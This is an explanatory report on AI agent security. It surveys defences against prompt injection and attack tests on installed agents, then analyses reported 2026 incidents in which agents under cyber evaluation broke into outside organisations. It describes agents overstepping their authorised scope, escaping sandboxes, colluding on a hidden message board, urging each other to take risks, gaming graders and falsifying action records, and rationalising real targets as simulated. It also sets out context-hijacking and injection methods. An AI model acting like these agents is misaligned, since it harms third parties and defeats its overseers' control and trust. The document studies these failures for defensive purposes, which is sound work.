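Hidden instructions in the invoice never reach the planning model. A false invoice could still cost the user up to $100, but the money would go to the restaurant's real account. The guests also get their message, because the planning model's context never picked up the restrictive labels.

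The payment still leaks a little information, because it tells the restaurant that the account held at least 90 dollars. Someone who sent invoices for many amounts could learn more by watching which ones the assistant paid. Costa and colleagues guarantee only "explicit secrecy", which covers secrets copied into an action but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. They consider a stronger guarantee impractical because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret.

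### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the model write its whole plan before it sees anything from outside. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between a privileged model that can use tools and a quarantined model that can only process text. For the dinner, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted language similar to Python.
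2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
3. If a step involves understanding a web page or an email, the program passes the text to the quarantined model. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name but cannot read.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the origins of the data against the policy, then makes the call or stops.

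The program might look like this:

```
pages  = search_web("restaurants near the office, table for six")
place  = quarantined_model("find a name and booking contact", pages)
book(place, people=6, day="Friday")
guests = contacts("Friday dinner")
send_email(guests, "See you on Friday at", place)
```

Hidden text on a restaurant page cannot add a line to this program. Its request for a bank letter reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot search the mailbox. The text can still cause that model to return the attacker's address as the booking contact. Only the policy check in step four can catch this, for example by refusing to send personal details to an address that came from a web page.

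*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with and without that check. CaMeL blocked every attack with the check in place, but 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models when it was removed. In two other trials, the user's task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Planning first gives little protection for tasks like this. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined what ran.

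Guaranteeing security without trusting the model greatly reduces how many tasks the agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system, also called SecureClaw. The CaMeL figure may be imprecise because it comes from a competitor's adaptation, but *The LLMbda Calculus* also found that task completion fell sharply when the policy checks were on.

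Some of the loss is avoidable. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, whereas CaMeL's planner has to write code for that output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL performed reasonably only with full descriptions of what each tool returns, and describes writing them as a modest, one-time job.

Other failures are harder to remove. In one of CaMeL's original tests, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that an attacker had changed. No label can determine whether the document's author was entitled to name the payee. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that several independent systems had trouble with the same few cases, and concludes that these cases show a limit of information-flow control in general.

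Agents that operate a computer through its screen pose a further problem because what they should click depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents, but a fake cookie banner could still misdirect a click. Two other models that checked the screen and the page's code had trouble catching fake banners without also flagging harmless pages.

### FIDES: hiding only what is necessary

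FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It hides a piece of data in a variable only if reading it would make the label of the model's context more restrictive. In a list of emails, for instance, the model might see trusted details such as dates but only variable names in place of the message texts. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them.

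FIDES also records an answer's type in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can let it influence an action that a paragraph would not be allowed to influence.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In their tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off, and none against FIDES with its checks turned on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was real. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

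| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. FIDES therefore reverses only part of the drop in completed tasks caused by the policies. Its completion rate also depends on the model. In the travel setting, GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, and FIDES completed 68% of tasks when it used OpenAI's o1 reasoning model instead.

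The losses also depend on the kind of task. An assistant can forward three emails to a colleague without knowing their contents, but it has to learn something about those contents to decide whether any email includes a meeting request. The right next step depended on the data in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model could help with some of these tasks, but the tested version of FIDES did not enforce that restriction on answers.

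The result of zero injections depends on the labels, which the researchers chose using the benchmark's known attacks. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company that deploys an assistant has no list of future attacks, and if it wrongly labels a field as trusted, the policy will let an attacker's text through.

FIDES can also use many more tokens (the units of text that models process) than CaMeL. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapted both designs to screen-based agents, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and FIDES used 29.6 times as many. FIDES sends the full history back to the planner at every step, whereas CaMeL plans once.

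### Simpler patterns and the Rule of Two

Developers can use the same idea without a full information-flow system. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

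| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the assistant cannot use what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Changing the text of an email that the plan already includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Getting a malicious document wrongly classified |
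| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads | Falsifying the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Falsifying values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Injections in the retrieved data, since the pattern targets hostile prompts |

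Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply several of these patterns to an email and calendar assistant. Even with a fixed plan, an attacker's email could make the assistant's reply include private information encoded in invisible characters, so a user who approved the reply would see nothing wrong.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule adapts Willison's trifecta, widening its third element, an outward channel, to include changes such as deleting a mailbox.

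For the dinner, one session could search the web with no access to the mailbox or card. The user would choose a restaurant from the results, and a new session would pay the deposit and write to the guests without opening any web pages. This works only if the first session passes on little more than the user's choice, because a page of notes could carry an injection into the second session.

The rule is easy to apply during design and needs no labels. But an assistant that manages an inbox all day needs all three properties nearly all the time. Meta acknowledges that the rule is a bad fit for background tasks where human approval is impractical. It also says that compliant designs can still fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

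### Four agents and sixteen attacks

A system whose security does not depend on the model can be tested without fooling the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker already controlled the model, and checking whether the surrounding software stops it. The paper's own enforcement layer lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points.

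*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares four agents that people install. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can extend itself with add-ons called skills. The other three are IronClaw, a version of OpenClaw designed for security; Nanobot, a deliberately small alternative; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container.

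They tried 16 attacks, each through either a malicious skill or a message from someone who was allowed to contact the agent. Before every run, they restored the virtual machine to the same clean state. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened, so the results did not depend on the agent's own report. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

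| Agent | Successful attacks | Attacks that did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 1 |

NemoClaw's results show why the position of a boundary matters. Its container protected the host computer well, and four of the five sandboxing attacks failed. But different users' conversations and different skills shared the container, and all five attacks on the separation between them succeeded. On all four agents, one user could extract another's data, and an attacker could get the agent to send messages to outsiders.

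These counts do not measure severity, and IronClaw did well partly because it lacks features that some attacks needed. Pirch and colleagues mostly used the recommended default settings, so an expert could make the agents safer. They also mainly used one model, Qwen3.5. Most attacks on IronClaw still worked with Gemini 2.5 or GPT-5.5, though some needed rewording. One attack, stealing another user's data, did not succeed on GPT-5.5 within the test's budget. So the model's behaviour made some difference, but most weaknesses were in the software.

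Many of the remedies are decades old. They include giving each tool only the data it needs, keeping users' sessions apart, restricting outgoing connections and storing logs where the agent cannot rewrite them.

### What developers deploy

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes both fixed limits and model-based defences. The fixed limits include sandboxes, restrictions on which files an agent can open and where it can send data, and tool permissions that expire after one use. Some agents have a "logged out" mode that browses without the user's credentials. Some developers also offer directories of vetted tools.

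Another measure stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed. This would block the trick of putting an account number in an address on the attacker's server, because no search engine would have indexed that exact address. Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, and they use classifiers to look for attacks.

The brief mentions CaMeL as a design pattern but gives no example of a product built on it. It attributes most practices to "some developers", so it doesn't show how common they are. It also argues that fixed controls alone may not give the right balance between security and usefulness. That position is understandable given the measured losses in completed tasks, but the developers who hold it also lose commercially when their product is less capable.

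Permissions that change with the task remain an open problem. The Forum suggests granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it when the task ends, but notes that this works poorly for recurring tasks. A user who wants their calendar updated from their inbox every day will not want to grant access each time.

### A correct check of the wrong policy

A reference monitor can enforce a policy perfectly and still allow harm, because someone has to turn the user's request into rules and may get them wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a site for software projects. A suitable policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change when the agent's context may already contain text written by strangers.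 Clearing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

Some systems have a model write the policy. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes Progent, which generates a least-privilege policy from the user's request and applies it to later tool calls. In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded. Generating the policy from the request alone keeps a hostile web page from influencing it, but the model may still misunderstand the request.

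The dinner request has several ambiguities of this kind. "Let the other guests know" might or might not include someone who declined yesterday. The 100-dollar limit might apply to the whole evening or only to each payment, and the second reading would permit the split payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that, in such translations, the user's words and the formal policy should agree about every action in every situation the agent could reach. The paper concedes that nobody can check this directly, because the words are ambiguous.

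Rules can also be hard to express in terms of the data available to the software. A monitor for a browser agent may receive only the screen position of a click, while the user cares whether the click pays a bill. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where a payment is easier to recognise.

A second model that judges each action can interpret vague rules, but it can't guarantee that every forbidden request is refused. Even if it refuses 99% of them, an attacker can search for the remaining 1%. A model is better suited to proposing a policy that people or ordinary software can inspect before the agent starts work.

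### Will better models make this unnecessary, or useless?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers two opposing objections. One is that robust models will be enough. Some models now resist nearly all attacks in their developers' tests, while strict system-level controls can prevent an agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. A user might reasonably prefer an assistant that is rarely fooled to one that often cannot do its job.

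The paper replies that a model's interpretation of an instruction is an unreliable basis for authorisation, and that a model can behave differently from one run to the next or when an attacker changes the input. The evidence that models are fragile is strong, because Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences that had done well in earlier tests. The argument about interpretation is weaker, because a formal policy inherits the ambiguity of the request it is based on. Such a policy does at least settle the interpretation before the agent reads untrusted text, and people can inspect it.

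So the objection fails where a single successful attack would do great damage, as with a whole mailbox or a bank account. It is stronger for small, reversible actions. An assistant that sorts newsletters probably does not need CaMeL, provided it cannot also read password-reset emails.

The other objection is that sufficiently capable models will break out of any confinement. It gained support when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during internal evaluations and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside connections for them and let supposedly separate agents communicate.

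The paper attributes the escape to violations of complete mediation, least privilege and secure information flow, and concludes that the escape does not prove containment ineffective. The diagnosis is fair, but it is a limited defence of containment, because one can find a violated principle after any escape and make the same argument after almost any number of failures. In practice, containment depends on engineers finding such gaps before a capable agent does. The paper accepts that this is difficult when containment relies on large, general-purpose services.

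Its better argument is that developers can tighten an explicit policy without weakening its existing protections. If the enforcement works, removing a permission leaves every previously forbidden action forbidden. Further training can't guarantee this, because a model that learns to resist a new attack may become more vulnerable to an old one. Engineers can also examine a reference monitor for flaws without waiting for an attack to reveal them.

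These advantages make confinement worth building, but they do not show that it will hold against much more capable models. The case for confinement is strongest when the trusted part of the system is small and the agent needs few outside services. A dinner assistant with one payment token and a short list of contacts comes close to meeting these conditions, unlike an agent that writes and runs its own software with access to package registries and shared servers.

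## What if an agent does harm with no attacker?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. No outsider controlled them. Over the next few weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in their tests had also acted against real people or organisations. The assigned tasks all involved hacking a practice target, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often an agent doing office work would do such things. They are better evidence of how an agent can end up doing real damage while working on an assigned task, without anyone directing it to.

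### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test and intended to keep them offline and isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards.

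According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands between 11 and 13 July on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never went into use. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

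Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI agent, which it had reported to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the alarm to the attack the next day.

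Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to step in. Agents were already leaving notes for one another during training in May, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic brought down a shared service, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response realised how much the agents were communicating.

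OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning text the models wrote as they worked. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes.

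OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how it was scored. The agents had already worked out the flags, but they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a grader would also check how they got them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had, without attacking Hugging Face.

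### Anthropic, AISI and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of them. The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company. The prompt said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake.

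| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, broke into a company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was simulated |
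| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in August the company found a fourth case, which had gone undetected since January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems.

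AISI's incident took place from 25 to 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems and then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in the most serious case, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm.

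Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, whereas Anthropic's six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. These rates are not a fair comparison of how dangerous the agents were, because they were counted differently. AISI's count includes failed attempts and covers only two challenges, in which it deliberately gave its agents internet access. Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a much wider range of tests.

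Meta's models also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing them. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular's spokesperson traced this to the same fault as Anthropic's incidents, so one supplier's mistake had exposed outsiders to several developers' models. It also reports that OpenAI reported a separate case in an Irregular test on 4 August. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular denied that there had been a "sandbox escape". That seems fair, since the connection was open, but it doesn't lessen the harm to the companies affected.

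### Were the tests at fault?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. AISI's setup also lacked explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the institute listed this and disabled safeguards among five possible contributing factors.

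Another fault in ExploitGym was that some of its tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the others.

So the evidence that faulty tests contributed is strong. But a faulty test explains only how an agent got an opportunity or ran out of legitimate options, not why it then attacked a stranger's systems. Deployed agents will also meet impossible tasks and chances to gain unauthorized access. For example, an agent asked to book a table for six on Friday may find that none is free, and the user's inbox may contain a friend's password for the restaurant's booking system.

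### Did the agents think it was a simulation?

If an agent treats a real company as part of an exercise, its task may require attacking that company. Practice environments often include realistic details, so a convincing website doesn't prove the target is real. This explanation fits much of what happened in Anthropic's tests. The research model broke into a company while treating everything it reached as simulated, then stopped when it found evidence to the contrary.

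In a more worrying example, Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that certify secure websites, and partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. When real computers began to install the package, it took them for scripted actors. Anthropic says the lengths the model went to were a problem regardless of what it believed.

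This conclusion also let the model finish its task. Researchers can't tell from one run whether it weighed the clues badly or whether its training favours any conclusion that allows it to continue. They could test this by giving the model the same clues in a task where it should stop if the setting is simulated. If it then concluded that the setting was real, the clues would not have determined its answer.

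False belief explains the other cases much less well. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real, although in two of the four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's reasoning included the line "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

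### Did training reward shortcuts?

Because reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, a model can earn a high score in a way the developer did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking, and further training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, while a shortcut produces the right answer with probability $q$ and, if it does, escapes the grader's notice with probability $e$. If an accepted answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the shortcut earns more on average whenever

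$$qe > p$$

On an impossible task, honest work has no chance of succeeding ($p = 0$), so a shortcut that occasionally goes unnoticed scores higher on average. Giving detected cheating a zero doesn't remove this advantage, because honest failure also gets zero. The grader would have to score detected cheating below honest failure.

OpenAI found that something like this had happened in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI's review found that such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. ExploitGym was an evaluation and gave no reward, so the claim is that the agents learned these habits in training. They were also more likely to join the message board when they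 were allowed more reasoning.

This explanation fits the impression of Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report and told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It is also better supported than any other account of the Hugging Face attack, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own retrospective review. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, removing the rewarded cheats from one copy's training, and compare them.

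Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own runs because the results might help others. One agent called this "altruistic" in its reasoning. Such behaviour is hard to explain if training had simply taught each agent to maximise its own score, although some of these agents already considered their own tasks lost and so had little to give up. OpenAI explains the cooperation by saying that it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and that the habit carried over to unofficial channels. Wijk and colleagues mention this possibility, but investigating it was outside their remit.

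### Is the problem more general?

A more worrying possibility is that the models generally tend to override other people's limits, including outside hacking tests. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but this describes only what they did in this case and does not establish how widely the tendency extends.

Some of the evidence points to a wider problem. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One continued after reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents in all the transcripts that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Instructions to hack cannot be the whole cause, because some agents had also overstepped in May, in training tasks that did not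 involve hacking. One agent, asked to complete a spreadsheet, tried to get around a block on internet access. Another, which was allowed online, used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a missing protein database file.

There is also evidence of restraint. One agent refused to join the attack. Another asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means deceiving a person to get access. The agents tried to mislead the automated grader much more than they tried to mislead people. Anthropic reports no sign that a model in its incidents was pursuing a goal of its own. AISI's case is less clear, because Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the institute as describing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" that it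 had not expected to be so severe.

"Reward hacking" and "general misalignment" may describe the same development. Training can reward a narrow trick, and the model can then learn a broad habit from it. It is still unclear how broad that habit is. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of this kind to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation at OpenAI covered neither question.

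### An insider without a salary

Security teams use the term insider risk for the harm that people with legitimate access might do, whether they are stealing, being careless or breaking rules to meet a deadline. An agent that uses legitimate access to do something unauthorised fits this category reasonably well. Companies already limit what each person can reach, require a second signature on large payments and keep records that staff cannot alter, and these precautions work whatever the motive.

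The comparison also helps explain why OpenAI missed the early signs. An insider's suspicious behaviour often has an innocent explanation, because the insider has a reason to be there. The staff on call traced the June alert to a hacking test, where they would have expected to see hacking. Many of the research workloads also shared one set of credentials for the service that the agents misused, which would have made it hard to tell which workload had done what, as it would be in a company whose staff all used one password.

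The comparison with employees is misleading about motives. Employees have salaries, reputations and careers to lose, and most fear prosecution. Agents in the message-board group looked for others that were close to the end of their computing budgets and urged them to take risks, sometimes successfully. Threatening to shut down such an agent would do little to deter it, since its run was about to end anyway. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but that changes only later versions, not an agent already at work, and it may also teach a model to avoid getting caught.

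Using copies of one model to check each other creates another difficulty, because they may make the same mistakes. Suppose two people must approve each payment, and each wrongly approves one fraudulent payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one fraudulent payment in a hundred gets through. If the approvers are instead two copies of the same model reading the same text, the figure could stay close to one in ten. The copies in the Hugging Face attack behaved very similarly. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues faced the same problem because they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

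Copies can also pass on their work. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Stopping one agent does not remove what it has already shared, whereas an employee who is dismissed takes most of what they know with them.

An agent is in one respect easier to investigate than a person, because developers can roughly recreate the situation it was in, change one instruction and see what happens. Nobody can do this with an employee. The test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would have behaved at work.

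### When a model treats the situation as a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to register, correctly or not, that it is in a test. It matters if the model also behaves differently as a result. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model treats the situation as a test, $h_T$ the rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and $h_R$ the rate in runs it treats as real. The overall rate is

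$$h = a\,h_T + (1-a)\,h_R$$

Suppose that $h_T$ is 0.1% and $h_R$ is 5%. If the model treats 90% of a developer's tests as tests, the developer will measure a harm rate of about 0.6%. If it treats only 5% of real use as a test, the rate after release will be about 4.8%, roughly eight times as high. Running more of the same tests would make the 0.6% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate after release.

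A model like Mythos 5, which published its package after concluding that nothing around it was real, might also do more harm in tests than in deployment. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), named after the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being observed, Abdelnabi and Salem studied whether models do more or less harm when they recognise a test. They identified activation patterns in open models that distinguish test-like from realistic prompts, then strengthened or weakened those patterns and compared the answers. Awareness of a test affected how readily the models complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Those models are now old, and a correction worked out for one model could make estimates of another's behaviour in deployment less accurate.

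In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's most recent model was the only one of the three that stopped. This is consistent with newer models responding better, but it is not a newer measurement. The company warns that the three cases were not a controlled comparison, because the models, tasks and clues all differed.

The Hugging Face attack also shows that a situation can be both a test and real. The agents correctly believed they were in an evaluation, and many also recognised that Hugging Face was outside it. They expected an automated grader to read the record of their actions, and some tried to falsify that record. Yet they discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, which a grader with full access could also have read. To predict what a model will do, a developer may need to know whether it recognises a test, who it expects to be checking, and what it expects them to see.

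After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the scaffold and system prompt it uses for Codex. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. This suggests that the original test greatly overstated how often customers' agents would do this. But the new prompt told the model to stay within bounds and may also have made the situation look more like real use, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. To separate them, OpenAI would have to keep the instructions fixed and vary only the clues that the model is in a test.

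## What should an agent tell others, and what changes when agents deal with agents?

An agent has to share some information about its user to book anything. A surgery needs to know why the user wants to see a doctor, and a restaurant needs a name and a time. Protecting the user's privacy therefore can't mean keeping everything secret, but an agent that disclosed everything it can read would be dangerous even without an attacker.

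The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed an alternative in 2004. Under her theory of contextual integrity, privacy is kept when information flows as the norms of its setting allow. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, describe a flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle, which covers the purpose and terms of the exchange. The dinner assistant might have to manage these two flows:

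| Parameter | Booking a doctor | Booking a restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, for the user | The assistant, for the user |
| Recipient | The surgery | The restaurant |
| Subject | The user | The user and one guest |
| Type of information | Name, phone number, symptoms, medication | Name, phone number, party size, a shellfish allergy |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | For Friday's meal only |

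Changing one entry can make a proper flow of information improper. The medication list can go to the surgery but not to the restaurant. The restaurant may use the phone number to confirm the table, but using it for advertising would break the terms on which it got the number. The allergy is a guest's, and the guest mentioned it so that the meal would be safe. The restaurant needs to know that one diner cannot eat shellfish, but probably not which one.

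Contextual integrity helps someone decide who may read what, and an information-flow label can enforce that decision. Contextual integrity does not always give a clear answer because, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, social norms vary, are partly subjective and change over time. For example, whether the agent should tell the restaurant that the dinner is for a sixtieth birthday depends on the person turning sixty.

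### Choosing the data before the conversation

In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the other party lies to an agent about the context. In their example, an assistant booking a restaurant table receives a message that aliens have invaded and will attack Earth unless it reveals the user's age. Some agents complied, reasoning that saving the planet mattered more than keeping the age private. A real attacker would use a more ordinary story, such as a new rule that restaurants must record diners' medication.

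They call this context hijacking, and it is harder to resist than an attempt to steal a password. An assistant can follow a rule never to reveal a password, but there is nearly always some setting where it should reveal the user's age or medical history, and the attacker only has to imitate that setting.

AirGapAgent splits the work between two models:

1. A model called the minimiser reads the user's task and the user's data, and selects what the task requires. It does this before the other party has sent anything.
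2. A second model talks to the other party and has only the selected data.
3. If the other party asks for something else, the request goes to the user, who can approve it.

A hijacked conversation can therefore expose only what the minimiser selected. An ordinary agent using Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data before the attack, but only 45% after a single hijacking question. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack.

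What an agent should share differs greatly between tasks. Bagdasarian and colleagues gave each invented user 26 pieces of information, and their labels for what to share with a doctor and with a restaurant differed on 13 of them. Each piece was a separate entry, such as "allergies" or "age", whereas a single message in a real mailbox can mix an allergy, a diagnosis and family gossip. The experiment also used only single questions, so it did not test an attacker who extracts details gradually. All the information was about the user, so the experiment did not cover details about other people, such as a guest's allergy.

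### Training a model to be discreet

Lan and colleagues tried to improve the model's own judgement. Their prompt tells the model to consider each piece of information and decide whether sharing it is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate, and only then to write its message. They also trained models to do this by reinforcement learning, using about 700 examples that GPT-4 had written. Leaving aside a penalty for answers in the wrong format, the reward is

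$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of keywords the message should contain, and $D$ is the set it should not contain. "Present" marks the keywords that appear in the message.

In one of their examples, a booking requires a name, a date and the number of guests, but not financial details or medical history. Suppose each item has one keyword. A message with all three required items and the medical history scores 1 − 1/2, or 0.5, because it leaks one of the two forbidden keywords. A message that omits the date and leaks nothing scores higher, at about 0.67, and an empty message scores zero. But if there were ten forbidden keywords, the message that leaks the medical history would score 0.9, more than the incomplete one. The reward also counts every forbidden keyword equally, whether it reveals a diagnosis or a favourite film, and could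 miss a leak phrased in different words.

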